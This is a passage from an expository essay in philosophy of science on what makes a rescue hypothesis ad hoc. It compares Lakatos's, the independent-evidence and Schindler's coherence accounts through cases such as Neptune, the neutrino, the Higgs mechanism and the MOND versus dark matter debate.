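It is also hard to say what the positive heuristic allows. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, notes Lakatos's admission that people can identify a programme's hard core and heuristic only with hindsight. Allan argues, following Feyerabend, that without clear rules for identifying them, historians can pick whatever suits them, but offers no such rules.

Whether the excuses for the misbehaving planet belong to Newton's programme depends on how its positive heuristic is described. Lakatos once summed up that heuristic as the idea that planets are "essentially gravitating spinning-tops of roughly spherical shape". This leads naturally to an unseen planet but not to dust or magnetic fields, so on this reading the later excuses may be foreign to the programme. If the heuristic is instead to look for a disturbing cause before doubting the law of gravity,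 all three excuses belong to it, and so would almost any other that physics allows. A defender can usually find a description of the programme that includes the latest rescue.

Lakatos also allowed the heuristic itself to change, which he called a creative shift. Two additions to Bohr's theory of the atom show how hard it can be to recognise one. The theory gave the frequencies of light from certain molecules as a fixed quantity times (m+1)² − m², where m is a whole number. For m = 0, 1 and 2, this gives 1, 3 and 5 times the fixed quantity, which did not match experiments. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m+1), which gives 2, 4 and 6 instead. Lakatos called this "sadly ad hoc", although it fitted the facts, but he counted Pauli's exclusion principle as a creative shift. Bohr's original plan contained neither. The obvious difference is that the exclusion principle also predicted facts that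 nobody yet knew, but the first two complaints already cover that. People may decide whether a surprising change belongs to the programme mainly by waiting to see whether it succeeds.

The hard core raises a similar doubt. Allan cites Musgrave's finding that not all Newtonians treated the core as beyond question, and that some proposed changing the mathematical form of the law of gravity. Allan suggests that most kept the law because it made sense to them. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, as light does when it spreads out from a point, and any other form would have seemed inexplicable. If so, these Newtonians protected the core because it fit with other things they knew, whereas Lakatos had treated protecting it as a matter of decision.

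### One meaning or three

In *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, Jeroen Smid denies that "ad hoc" has several senses, and he supports this with three tests that linguists use for ambiguity. First, "Jane and Anna got credit from the bank for their work" is confusing if one of them got a loan and the other got praise, because "credit" has two meanings. "Jane and Anna gave ad hoc solutions to a paradox and an experimental anomaly" is not confusing. Second, an ambiguous word resists being left out. If Jane wanted to take part in a marathon and Anna wanted to organise it, one can't say that Jane wanted to run the marathon and Anna did too. But "Lorentz once proposed an ad hoc solution and so did Tarski" sounds fine, even though Hendrik Lorentz was a physicist and Alfred Tarski a logician. Third, it can be true that Jane both did and didn't want to run the marathon, if she wanted to organise it but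 not take part. Smid finds no such reading of the claim that a solution was ad hoc but was not ad hoc.

These tests make a fair case that "ad hoc" means the same thing in physics and philosophy. They do less damage to Lakatos's account, because his three senses all concern changes to scientific theories. A closer test would be the sentence "the Cartesians' hidden mechanism and Crookes's theories were both ad hoc", since the first predicted nothing new and the second made predictions that failed. That sounds fine, but so does "parking here and robbing the bank are both illegal", and there is more than one way to break the law. Lakatos suggested, perhaps not very seriously, that his three usages would make a good entry in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, and Smid is probably right that they are not separate dictionary meanings. But the three defects could still be real and distinct if the word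 had a single meaning, such as "an unsatisfactory way of dealing with a problem".

Smid's stronger objection is that scientists do not seem to use the word as Lakatos's first two definitions require. They have called hypotheses ad hoc even when these made new, testable predictions. Nobody can currently test string theory, a speculative theory of the basic constituents of matter, but Smid knows of no one who calls it ad hoc for that reason. Smid thinks that scientists who call a hypothesis ad hoc are really complaining that it fails to explain. Lakatos could reply that scientists use the word loosely and that he was proposing standards, but he would then need another reason to think his standards are right. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin remarked that the successive refinements of the definition had come to resemble "a degenerating research program".

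## Independent evidence as the mark of a good rescue

Most philosophers have kept one of Lakatos's three complaints, that none of a rescue's new predictions has come true. According to Schindler, the most popular account of ad hocness is that a hypothesis is ad hoc if the only evidence for it is the anomaly that prompted it. It stops being ad hoc when someone finds other evidence for it. Grünbaum, for example, concluded that an ad hoc hypothesis may have many further consequences, but that at the time they have either not been tested or turned out to be false.

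This is a stricter demand than Popper's. Popper would have been satisfied as soon as the woman with the rash thought of a way to test whether the prawns had caused it. On the independent-evidence account, her hypothesis is ad hoc until she eats prawns on an evening without pills and wakes up with another rash.

Worrall's clearest example comes from pseudoscience. Immanuel Velikovsky believed that a huge piece of Jupiter broke off, passed close to the Earth several times as a comet and finally became the planet Venus. These encounters supposedly parted the Red Sea and brought down the walls of Jericho. Other peoples who kept good records at the time should have mentioned such catastrophes in them, but some did not. Velikovsky replied that the trauma had made these peoples collectively forget the events. His revised theory has a new and true consequence, that those peoples left no records of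 the catastrophes. But he had used the missing records to decide who had forgotten, so he could hardly have got this wrong. Worrall therefore counts evidence in favour of a rescue only if the rescuer did not use it to build the hypothesis.

Worrall thinks the only important difference between the two planets Le Verrier proposed is that astronomers found Neptune and did not find Vulcan. He also thinks that support comes in degrees. Ptolemy's followers explained why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards by adding a smaller circle, an epicycle, to its orbit. The epicycle also correctly implied that Mars is brightest when it seems to move backwards, so it had some independent support. Copernicus's theory had more, because both facts follow from the idea that the Earth regularly overtakes Mars as they orbit the Sun.

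Elliott Sober makes a similar demand of the argument that God designed the human eye. To say how likely an eye is if God exists, we must assume something about what God wants. Sober objects to assumptions whose only support is that they would explain the eye.

### Leplin's conditions

Jarrett Leplin worked out the most detailed account of ad hocness in 1975. It concerns hypotheses added to a theory to deal with an awkward experimental result. Friederich, Harlander and Karaca (2013), in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, set out his five conditions, all of which such a hypothesis must meet to be ad hoc.

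The result must conflict with the theory alone but not with the theory and the hypothesis together. It must be the only available result that supports the hypothesis, and the hypothesis must have no other use in the theory's subject area and no independent theoretical support. The hypothesis must be consistent with accepted theory and with the essential claims of the theory it saves. There must be no sufficient grounds for thinking the hypothesis true or for thinking it false. Finally, the theory must have other problems, connected with this one, that together suggest the theory is not fundamental and that cannot be solved satisfactorily without changing it.

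Because of the last condition, calling a hypothesis ad hoc also expresses doubt about the theory it is supposed to save. Schindler objects that a theory with only one anomaly could then never have an ad hoc rescue, which seems wrong. Friederich and colleagues treat the evidence condition as central.

### Beliefs and the evidence for them

Leplin's consistency condition requires every ad hoc hypothesis to be compatible with accepted beliefs, so pointing out that a rescue is compatible with them does not defend it.

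A closer fit with a worldview does not help much either. Velikovsky was a psychoanalyst, and to someone who thinks that individuals repress painful memories, it may seem natural that a whole society could too. But the only sign that these particular peoples had forgotten a catastrophe was that they hadn't written about one. Similarly, everyone the healer's patient knows believes that poisons leave through the skin, but her rash is still the only evidence that any are leaving hers.

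Some background beliefs do rest on evidence that bears on the rescue. If prawns have given a woman a rash most times she has eaten them, those earlier rashes are independent evidence that prawns caused the latest one. They would be equally good evidence even if the idea clashed with everything else she believed. Leplin gives fit slightly more weight than Worrall does, because he also counts independent theoretical support, meaning that the principles of some other viable theory give good reason to propose the hypothesis. It is not enough that the hypothesis seems natural to people who share the defender's worldview.

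### The neutrino from 1930 to 1956

Pauli's neutrino shows how the verdict on a rescue can change over time. In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and turns into a different nucleus. The two nuclei have definite energies, so physicists expected all the electrons from one kind of nucleus to have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that they have a range of energies. The electrons might all have started with the same energy, with some losing part of it on the way out. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the heat from a radioactive sample in a container that should have caught any such losses. They found only about a third of the energy expected if every electron had started with the maximum.

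Bohr was prepared to accept that individual decays do not conserve energy. In a December 1930 letter to colleagues, Pauli instead proposed what he called a desperate remedy, an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, that would account for the missing energy. He hoped it would also explain a second anomaly. Physicists thought that a nitrogen nucleus consisted of 14 protons and 7 electrons, an odd total, but it behaved as if the total were even. Pauli supposed that the nucleus also contained some of his new particles. His hypothesis looked better for explaining two anomalies instead of one. But in 1932 Chadwick discovered the neutron, and a nucleus of 7 protons and 7 neutrons solved the nitrogen problem without Pauli's particle. The missing energy was then the only reason to believe in the neutrino.

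In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory in which the nucleus creates the electron and the neutrino at the moment of decay. The theory gave the right general shape for the spread of electron energies. In the same year, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos would pass through matter so easily that there was no practical way of observing them. In 1942 James Allen detected nuclei recoiling after a related kind of decay, as would happen if an unseen particle had flown off in the other direction. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines put a detector next to a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. Very occasionally, a neutrino (strictly, an antineutrino) should hit a proton and turn it into a neutron and a positron, producing two flashes a few millionths of a second apart. Cowan and Reines found about three such pairs an hour.

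On the independent-evidence account, the neutrino was ad hoc in 1930 but not in 1956. The years between are harder to judge, partly because, as Friederich and colleagues note, Leplin's conditions don't make clear whether "an experimental result" means a single number or a whole set of measurements. If the anomaly was only that energy went missing, the spread of electron energies was independent evidence by 1934, but if the anomaly was the whole spread, there was little independent evidence until Allen's recoil measurements.

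Pauli's hypothesis fitted the physics of 1930 about as well as a rescue can, since almost every other measurement agreed with the conservation of energy. That was a good reason to prefer it to Bohr's suggestion. But physicists had tested the law mostly outside the nucleus, and Bohr and Pauli disagreed about what happens inside it.

### Was Neptune ever ad hoc?

Supporters of the account often illustrate it with Neptune, which they say was an ad hoc hypothesis until Galle saw the planet. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, quoted in the Conjectures and Refutations blog post *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018), call the hypothesis ad hoc, but they also report that most astronomers already thought an unknown planet was responsible for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Leplin noted in 1982 that there is no evidence astronomers considered the hypothesis ad hoc or unsound. Schindler concludes that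 a lack of independent evidence cannot be enough to make a hypothesis ad hoc. Scott's *Moving Too Fast* (2011) also counts Neptune as a rescue that was not ad hoc, along with Vulcan, a planet that did not exist.

Worrall can avoid part of this objection because he calls the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc only in the neutral sense. The objection is stronger against anyone who thinks the hypothesis was defective until Neptune was sighted on 23 September 1846. Still, the astronomers' silence is not very strong evidence, since they may have found the hypothesis likely and also thought only a sighting could settle the matter.

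They also had a little independent evidence. In the 1820s the astronomer Friedrich Bessel had suggested that gravity might act differently on different bodies, which could have explained the motion of Uranus without a new planet. By the 1840s, experiments that did not depend on observations of Uranus had refuted this, which gave some support to the remaining explanations, including a new planet.

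### The Higgs boson

Schindler's other main example, the Higgs mechanism, is more recent. The standard model, physicists' theory of elementary particles, relies on a mathematical symmetry that would leave all the particles with no mass unless something further is assumed. In 1967 Steven Weinberg solved this problem with the Higgs mechanism, which adds a field and lets particles acquire mass by interacting with it. If the field exists, there should also be a new particle, the Higgs boson. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced on 4 July 2012 that they had found a particle of this kind.

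Before then, many physicists had called the mechanism ad hoc, and Friederich and colleagues collected their reasons. Nobody had seen the particle, and it would be the only elementary particle without spin. Physicists can explain a similar mechanism in superconductors by the behaviour of pairs of electrons, but in the standard model they assume the mechanism without explaining it. Gian Francesco Giudice of CERN complained that the Higgs part of the theory looks "frightfully ad hoc" and needs 13 numbers that scientists can get only from experiments. If the model holds up to extremely high energies, two huge quantities must also cancel to about 34 decimal places to give the boson its observed mass, and nobody knows why they should.

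Strictly speaking, the Higgs mechanism never met Leplin's conditions, because it did not save a theory from a new result. Physicists had known for decades that electrons have mass. Friederich and colleagues therefore loosen the first condition, so that the hypothesis may remove any serious shortcoming of a theory. They also ask whether there was independent evidence before 2012. Weinberg's model implied a relation between the masses of the W and Z particles, and experiments had confirmed it. But evidence for a rescue has to bear on the part that people doubt, and critics disliked the idea of an elementary particle without spin. The confirmed relation was no evidence for such a particle, because a Higgs boson made of smaller parts could have led to the same relation.

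Friederich and colleagues conclude that the mechanism was no longer ad hoc after the discovery, although all the other complaints about it remained. Schindler replies that if the reasons for calling it ad hoc are still there, it is still ad hoc. He also doubts that the discovery changed the minds of the physicists they quote. One of them, Christof Wetterich, was repeating an argument he had first published in 1984.

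They seem to be arguing about two complaints that physicists expressed with the same word. The discovery gave people an excellent reason to believe in the Higgs boson, but it did not explain why the boson has the features it has. For someone deciding whether to believe a rescue hypothesis, having a good reason to believe it matters more than having that kind of explanation. Even Schindler thinks scientists should keep a hypothesis that agrees with the evidence, ad hoc or not, until they have a better one.

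### A label that can wear off

On the independent-evidence account, a hypothesis can stop being ad hoc once independent evidence supports it. J. Christopher Hunt's *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* calls the label meaningless for this reason. But many useful labels are temporary. Police need to know which murders are unsolved, even though some will later be solved. Leplin's conditions also require that an ad hoc hypothesis might be true, so a later success does not show that the label was a mistake.

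Gerald Holton's finding that scientists use words like "artificial" for hypotheses they dislike also raises the doubt that calling a hypothesis ad hoc is only a matter of taste. Schindler reports Holton's point that even the same scientist may regard a hypothesis as ad hoc at one time and as sound at another. Schindler answers that scientists can be wrong about this, as about anything else. Friederich and colleagues add that physicists gave reasons for disliking the Higgs mechanism, for example that all other known cases of broken symmetry have an underlying explanation. The principle that broken symmetries have such explanations may turn out to be false, but it is more than a matter of taste.

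### Predicting a fact and fitting one

On the independent-evidence account, an anomaly is weak evidence for a hypothesis invented to explain it. Philosophers have long debated this issue by asking whether evidence supports a theory more if the theory predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising must be true, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought that the advantage of prediction was imaginary. People who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some grounds for it in what they already know, and he thought that these grounds, together with the data, are what support the hypothesis. If he was right, a rescue with good grounds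 in existing knowledge should be no weaker for coming after the anomaly.

An example from Howson shows that evidence can support a hypothesis designed to fit it. Suppose you draw a thousand tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 600 are black. If you then propose that about 60 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black, the draws strongly support this, even though you got the figure from them.

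Worrall's explanation is that such support depends on already having evidence for the underlying theory. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern it makes after passing through two slits. The pattern supports the claim that sodium light has this wavelength if there is already evidence that light is a wave, but it does not by itself support the wave theory. Similarly, astronomers used the motion of Uranus to work out where Neptune should be if Newton was right, and they already had a great deal of evidence that he was. The healer's patient has no such evidence for the theory of poisons, so her rash does little to support the claim that poisons are leaving her body.

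Peter Lipton still gave a reason to be suspicious of fitting a theory to known results. Scientists who already know the result have a motive to fudge, that is, to force the theory to agree with the data at the expense of a good explanation. Scientists who make a prediction can't do this, because they don't yet know the result. The Encyclopedia's example is phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. When chemists found that some things get heavier when they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.

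People are poor judges of their own fudges. A scientist may think that an addition fits perfectly when colleagues can see that it does not, as they might with negative weight, whatever its history. The judge of the fit is usually the theory's defender, who wants to save it. This seems to be a good reason to ask for independent evidence even when a rescue appears to fit a worldview.

### What scientists think

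In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* (2024), Schindler reported an online survey of 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, all with a doctorate or studying for one. He recruited them through email lists, social media and heads of departments. Another 226 people started the survey but did not finish.

Schindler first asked whether new phenomena that a theory correctly predicted are better evidence for it than known phenomena it explains. Among natural scientists, 54.7% chose the new phenomena, 11.7% chose the known ones, and 33.6% said they count the same. The philosophers' answers were almost identical. Only 36.4% of social scientists preferred predictions, and 42.5% said both count the same. Schindler suggests that this may be because societies are so complicated that they are hard to predict reliably.

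He then asked about the use of ad hoc hypotheses. About a quarter of the natural and social scientists said that nobody should ever use them, while 19.6% of the natural scientists and 12.5% of the social scientists said that they are nothing to worry about. Most people in every group said that they are sometimes acceptable, for instance if they help to develop a new theory, if there is no alternative or if scientists use them only temporarily. These answers count against Hunt's view that "ad hoc" only expresses personal taste, though many respondents may simply have learned to disapprove of the term.

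In the last question, respondents read that ad hoc hypotheses are introduced to save a theory from refutation, and were asked what other features identify them. The table gives the percentage of each group who agreed with each suggestion. A free parameter is a number that a theory does not fix, so scientists can set it to match the data.

| An ad hoc hypothesis ... | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
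|---|---|---|---|
| has no independent empirical support | 60.3 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
| has many free parameters | 54.2 | 59.3 | 51.2 |
| is not testable | 50.9 | 48.2 | 44.2 |
| doesn't cohere well with what we know | 43.5 | 40.0 | 39.5 |

Independent evidence came first in all three groups, but many people evidently agreed with more than one suggestion, so the survey does not show that scientists share a single definition. A lack of coherence, the feature Schindler thinks essential, came last, perhaps partly because of the wording. A hypothesis that "doesn't cohere well with what we know" sounds like one that conflicts with accepted knowledge, but Schindler objects to hypotheses that accepted knowledge gives no good reason to believe. For example, the hypothesis that poisons caused the rash could be consistent with everything a doctor knows about skin, and the doctor could still have no reason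 to believe it.

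## The coherence account and the case against it

In Schindler's view, scientists who call a hypothesis ad hoc are complaining, like that doctor, that nothing else they accept gives them a good reason to believe it.

### Good reasons and where they come from

Suppose someone introduces an auxiliary hypothesis H to save a theory T from an anomaly E, and let B be the accepted background theories. On Schindler's coherence account, H is ad hoc if and only if E is evidence for H and neither T nor B gives good reason to believe H rather than its denial. Rescue hypotheses trivially meet the first condition, since defenders choose them to account for the anomaly. If H fixes the value of some quantity, it is ad hoc unless T or B gives a reason for that value rather than another.

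On the coherence account, T or B must give a good reason for H, not merely be consistent with it. The clearest such reason is a proof of H from T or B, but these theories can also explain why H would be true, for example by supplying a cause, or rule out the alternatives. Evidence for H itself, however strong, is not the right kind of reason. For example, Planck's formula for the radiation of hot bodies rested on the assumption that energy comes in packets, and physicists worked for decades to find a theory that gave a reason for it. On the coherence account, the assumption was ad hoc until they did. Schindler thinks such a hypothesis can still help science, because it gives people a reason to look for a better theory.

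Schindler names Ernan McMullin, a philosopher of science, as perhaps the first to connect ad hocness with a lack of coherence. McMullin held that a theory that makes causal sense of a whole series of facts is more likely to be true than one that leaves them unexplained. Schindler finds this too sketchy and allows other kinds of reason besides causes. He also treats ad hocness as a matter of degree, so that a hypothesis is less ad hoc the more reasons support it and the better those reasons are. Scientists may weigh these reasons differently, but whether a reason exists is a matter of fact, so someone who calls a hypothesis ad hoc can be mistaken.

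As it stands, this definition would let the healer's community defend the poison hypothesis. Their theory of illness implies that poisons often leave through the skin, which looks like a good reason to think that this happened to the woman with the rash. Schindler prevents this by requiring the theories that supply the reasons to have empirical support of their own, because otherwise people could excuse any ad hoc hypothesis with an "arbitrarily cooked-up theory". He also thinks that evidence justifies beliefs and that coherence only makes its support stronger or weaker, so beliefs do not justify one another merely by cohering. He does not say how much empirical support a background theory needs before it can support a hypothesis.

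In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Argument from Coherence*, Schindler (2018) then uses his account to argue for scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are true or close to it. The philosophers Patrick Duerr and William Wolf are more cautious in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*. They think that a rescue with little ad hocness can "piggy-back" on the credibility of the theories behind it, and is only as trustworthy as they are. Le Verrier's Vulcan fitted Newton's physics well but did not exist. For Duerr and Wolf, to judge a hypothesis ad hoc is to judge its plausibility given what people already believe, which is little guide to whether it is true.

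### Why Venus stays near the Sun

Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun, and Venus never more than 47. In the Earth-centred system of the Greek astronomer Ptolemy, each planet moves on an epicycle, a circle whose centre goes round the Earth. To keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun, Ptolemy had to assume that the centres of their epicycles always lie on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Neither his system nor the physics of the time gave a reason for this, so Schindler calls the assumption ad hoc.

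In Copernicus's system, Mercury and Venus orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. If the orbits are circles, the largest angle between either planet and the Sun, as seen from Earth, depends only on the ratio of the planet's orbital radius to the Earth's. That ratio is the sine of the angle, so Venus's largest angle of 47 degrees puts it at about 0.73 of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

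Copernicus used epicycles too and did not object to them in Ptolemy's system. He objected that the system's parts did not fit together, and compared Ptolemy's followers to an artist who takes hands, feet and a head from different models and ends up with "a monster rather than a man". Schindler adds that Ptolemy's system correctly predicted that Venus would remain within 47 degrees of the Sun, but gave no reason to believe the prediction. He concludes that a hypothesis can make a successful prediction and still be ad hoc.

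The contrast is a little less sharp than Schindler makes it. The idea that planets go round the Sun does not imply that Venus's orbit is smaller than the Earth's. Mars also goes round the Sun, yet it can appear anywhere along its path through the sky. Astronomers inferred that Venus's orbit is smaller from the anomaly itself, which is that Venus never appears far from the Sun. But the smaller orbit has other consequences, such as that Venus, unlike Mars, can pass between the Earth and the Sun. Supporters of independent tests can claim this as a success for their own account, and Schindler accepts that the example suits them as well.

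### Dark matter or different gravity

Astronomers face a similar choice today. By Newton's law, a star orbiting at distance r from a galaxy of mass M feels an acceleration of GM/r², where G is a constant. An orbit at speed v requires an acceleration of v²/r, so v² = GM/r, and stars further out should move more slowly. In spiral galaxies, the speeds level off instead. Most physicists conclude that galaxies contain a lot of unseen "dark matter", which would make up about 85% of all matter. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law. In his modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, gravity departs from Newton's law below an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, roughly 80 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface.

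Far below a₀, the acceleration in MOND is the square root of the product of a₀ and the Newtonian acceleration, or √(GMa₀)/r. Setting this equal to v²/r cancels r and gives v⁴ = GMa₀. The speed therefore doesn't depend on distance, as Milgrom intended, and its fourth power is proportional to the galaxy's mass. Galaxies do follow such a relation. Duerr and Wolf grant that this is surprising if dark matter governs the speeds, because chance plays such a large part in how galaxies form. They also grant that MOND may predict the behaviour of galaxies better than the standard model of cosmology does.

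Duerr and Wolf nevertheless find MOND severely ad hoc. The theory needs a function to connect its two regimes of gravity smoothly, and nothing determines the function's exact shape. In Milgrom's original formula, a group of bodies can accelerate with no outside force, which violates the conservation of momentum. Milgrom also had to suppose that the pull of the surrounding galaxy alters gravity inside a star cluster, because some clusters did not behave as MOND would otherwise imply. Later versions repair some of these faults and add others. One called TeVeS has extra fields, a free function and three free parameters, and implies that gravitational waves and light travel at different speeds. In 2017 astronomers observed both from a collision of two neutron stars, and the speeds agreed to about one part in 10¹⁵. A newer version matches this result and the large-scale observations, but Duerr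 and Wolf object that its inventors adjusted it to do so by adding a field that imitates dark matter.

Duerr and Wolf judge dark matter more leniently. Einstein's theory of gravity has passed many tests, and given that theory, the movements of galaxies imply unseen matter, just as the movements of Uranus implied an unseen planet. The bending of light by clusters of galaxies and the pattern of radiation left over from the early universe are further evidence for dark matter. However, the standard theory of particles contains nothing that could be the missing matter. Duerr and Wolf think that leading candidates such as the axion, a hypothetical particle, are only mildly ad hoc, because physicists first proposed them to solve other problems. Schindler's proviso seems to count against this view, because the theories that motivate these particles go beyond established physics and, as Duerr and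 Wolf concede, have no empirical support yet.

Duerr and Wolf are severe towards MOND partly because they define "ad hoc" more broadly than Schindler's precise wording does. On that wording, a rescue is ad hoc only if it fits neither the theory it saves nor the background, although Schindler also gives a looser version with "or". Duerr and Wolf use the looser version, so a rescue is ad hoc if it fails to fit at least one of the two. They also let the hypothesis H be a change to the theory itself. Milgrom was not trying to rescue Newton's law, so on a strict reading MOND would not be a candidate for the label.

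The newest evidence has not settled the matter. *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025) reports that nobody has directly detected a dark matter particle. It also explains that astronomers are now studying wide binaries, pairs of stars thousands of times further apart than the Earth and the Sun, because dark matter cannot account for any unusual motion in them. Dark matter would make up only about one part in 100,000 of the mass within such an orbit. According to *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026), MOND implies that these stars move about 18% faster relative to each other than Newton's law allows.

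In January 2026 Kyu-Hyun Chae and colleagues reported in *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026) that 36 such pairs do not obey Newton's law. The next month *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) found no such effect once unreliable data were excluded, and rated Newton's law up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND on its cleanest sample. An unnoticed third star can make a pair seem to move too fast. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) and *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems* (2026) also favoured Newton's law, while *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) found the anomaly again. In October Chae, Park and Yoon disputed a Newtonian reading of the 36 pairs in *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*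 (2026). The evidence leans towards Newton's law. Better data from the Gaia space telescope, covering 66 months of observations, became public on 2 December 2026, as Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026) announced. *Estimator forensics* fixed its method for analysing these data before anyone could see them.

Both sides face other problems. Quanta Magazine's *Triplet of ‘Ghostly’ Galaxies Hints at What Dark Matter Is — and Isn’t* (2026) describes three galaxies that seem to have no dark matter, perhaps because of a collision. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the law of gravity itself is different, since the law should be the same in every galaxy. The blogger tritonstation complains in *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (2026) that no model of dark matter yet explains naturally why galaxies behave as MOND predicts.

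MOND's defenders have their own rescue hypothesis for galaxy clusters. Frontier's *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters* (2026) summarises a study of 106 clusters by the astronomer Françoise Combes. MOND needs 4 to 10 times less mass in them than Newton's law does, but it still needs some that nobody can see. Combes investigates whether this unseen mass could be ordinary matter that gives off no light, such as dead stars or small, dense clouds of cold gas. Astronomers know that both exist, so the suggestion fits background knowledge better than an unknown particle does. It fits less well with the aim of explaining galaxies without hidden matter. If astronomers found good reason to expect enough dead stars and cold gas in clusters, the rescue would pass under Schindler's strict wording but could still fail under Duerr and Wolf's.

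### The argument that fit changes nothing

People who follow Popper, or who ask for independent evidence, can reject the coherence account with a short argument.

1. Whether a rescue is ad hoc depends on why its defenders adopted it and on what else they can test it on.
2. Fit with background beliefs makes a rescue more plausible, but does not change why its defenders adopted it or what else they can test it on.
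3. Therefore fit does not stop a rescue from being ad hoc.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. In the neutral sense of "ad hoc", the conclusion is obviously true but is not a criticism. In the critical sense, it is disputed whether the defect lies in the defender's purpose and the lack of other tests.

Schindler infers from the cases of Neptune and the Higgs mechanism that the defect in ad hoc hypotheses is arbitrariness. If he is right, a good reason for believing such a hypothesis removes the defect, so fit with a wider worldview does more than make the hypothesis easier to believe. The table compares the verdicts on four cases.

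| Rescue | Coherence account | Independent-evidence account |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune, just before Galle saw it | not ad hoc | ad hoc, or nearly so |
| Vulcan in 1859 | not ad hoc | ad hoc |
| Higgs mechanism after 2012 | ad hoc | not ad hoc |
| The healer's poisons | ad hoc, if the theory of poisons lacks support | ad hoc |

As with the Higgs boson, this disagreement is partly about what "ad hoc" means, since arbitrariness and a lack of independent evidence are both reasons to be dissatisfied with a hypothesis. But the argument above is meant to show that fitting a wider worldview cannot help a hypothesis, and it can't show this by assuming that arbitrariness is not a defect.

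The premise that fit leaves the defender's reasons unchanged can also be challenged. Suppose prawns have given the woman a rash most times she has eaten them. She blamed the prawns only after this morning's rash, but her background beliefs already gave her reason at dinner to expect one. Fit can affect what else is testable, too. Newton's theory let Le Verrier calculate the mass and position of the planet he proposed, so Galle knew where to point the telescope. Without such a theory, the planet would have been much harder to look for.

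An opponent can answer that prior belief is a poor test of a reason. The healer's patient believed long before her rash that poisons leave through the skin, whereas few astronomers in 1781, when Herschel found Uranus, would have said that a further planet was likely to be where Neptune is. By this test, the poison hypothesis does better than the Neptune hypothesis. The defender of fit therefore has to require beliefs that rest on evidence, as Schindler's proviso does, and the opponent can then say that the evidence, rather than the fit, justifies the hypothesis. The prawns count as a reason because of the earlier rashes, which anyone who asks for independent evidence would also accept.

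This reply seems right about the prawns, but it doesn't cover every case. The orbits of moons and comets were evidence for Newton's theory, but they supported the existence of a planet beyond Uranus only through that theory, together with the irregularities in Uranus's motion. A well-supported theory can therefore lend a rescue some credibility without any separate observation of the thing proposed. The premise that fit changes only plausibility is correct about beliefs with no evidence behind them, but it is too strong if it means that fit never supplies a good reason of this kind.

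The coherence account has its own difficulty here. Schindler says that Newton's theory gave good reason to believe in another planet "given the irregularities" of Uranus's orbit, so he uses the anomaly together with the theory. But any defender can do that, because someone who is certain of a theory and accepts the anomaly must conclude that something explains it away. The theory therefore has to favour the particular rescue over its rivals, as Newton's did once astronomers had ruled out a comet and a large moon, but it isn't obvious how strongly. Pauli argued from the conservation of energy to an unseen particle much as Le Verrier argued from gravity to an unseen planet, yet Duerr and Wolf list the neutrino among the ad hoc hypotheses that turned out to be true. Duerr and Wolf could reply that the law gave a reason to believe that something carried the energy away, but not that it was a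 particle of this kind. That would match their view of dark matter, but it would also make many ordinary rescues partly ad hoc.

### Whose background counts?

Astronomers could object to Copernicus that if the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift a little during the year, and nobody could see any shift. Copernicus replied that the stars were much further away than people thought. He was right, and astronomers measured the shift in the nineteenth century. But the accepted theories of his time did not support such distances, so Schindler counts the reply as ad hoc. It would not have been ad hoc in a community that already believed in an enormous universe and had evidence for it.

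Within one period, "accepted background theories" is clear enough if everyone accepts roughly the same ones, but the healer's community and the doctor do not. If each community may use its own beliefs, both can defend their rescues as not ad hoc, and the charge of ad hocness will persuade only people who already agree with it. If the majority's beliefs decide, dissenters' hypotheses will look ad hoc because they dissent. Schindler's best available answer is the proviso about empirical support, which makes both communities show their evidence. They may still disagree about what that evidence shows. The community may point to the many patients who had a rash and then got better, and the doctor will reply that most people who have a rash get better.

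Scientists who share the same evidence can weigh it differently. Dark matter leaves the law of gravity alone and adds a new kind of matter, while MOND changes the law and adds no new matter. Duerr and Wolf admit that there is no obvious way to decide whether fitting the known laws matters more than fitting the known kinds of matter. *Annotated bibliography* (2023) reports that the astronomer David Merritt regards dark matter as the ad hoc hypothesis, one that cosmologists added to save their model from contrary evidence. Two supporters of MOND, Robert Sanders and Stacy McGaugh, granted in 2002 that MOND was "largely ad hoc", which suggests that people can sometimes recognise a poor fit in their own theory.

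*Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology* (2026) also notes that each camp accuses the other of being ad hoc, but denies that this makes the term useless. It proposes rating hypotheses on a scale, by how well they connect at a given time with the whole network of physical phenomena. Hypotheses are then judged against what is known to happen instead of what a community believes, which helps in the healer's case. The poisons connect with little that anyone has observed, whereas a prawn allergy connects with reactions in other people and to other foods. The proposal helps less with dark matter, where the two sides agree about most of the phenomena but disagree about which ones a theory most needs to explain.

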